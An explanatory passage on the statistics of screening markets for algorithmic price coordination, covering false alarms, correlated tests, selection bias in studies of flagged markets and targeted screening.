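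A second test with the same error rates would leave about 13 real cases and two or three false alarms, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two tests based on the same prices may make related errors, since an unrecorded cost increase could cause a false alarm in both. An authority would do better to follow a price screen with different evidence, such as sales data, program settings or emails.

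The number of flags is also a poor guide to how common coordination is. If the screen wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of competitive markets instead of 5 percent, it would produce 65 flags in 1,000 markets even if nobody coordinated. To measure the error rate, researchers would need markets where they already knew whether the algorithms were coordinating. For algorithms that learn independently, such markets exist only in simulations.

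Studies that examine only suspected markets can overstate how common coordination is. A researcher who investigated the 65 flagged markets without error would find coordination in 25 percent of them, although the true rate across all 1,000 markets is 2 percent. If the researcher had chosen the markets because their prices were high, those prices could not then count as new evidence of coordination.

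Screening suspected markets can still make sense for an authority that wants to find individual cases. If complaints or leaked emails point to 100 markets, and firms coordinate in half of them, the same screen would produce 40 correct flags and only two or three false ones.
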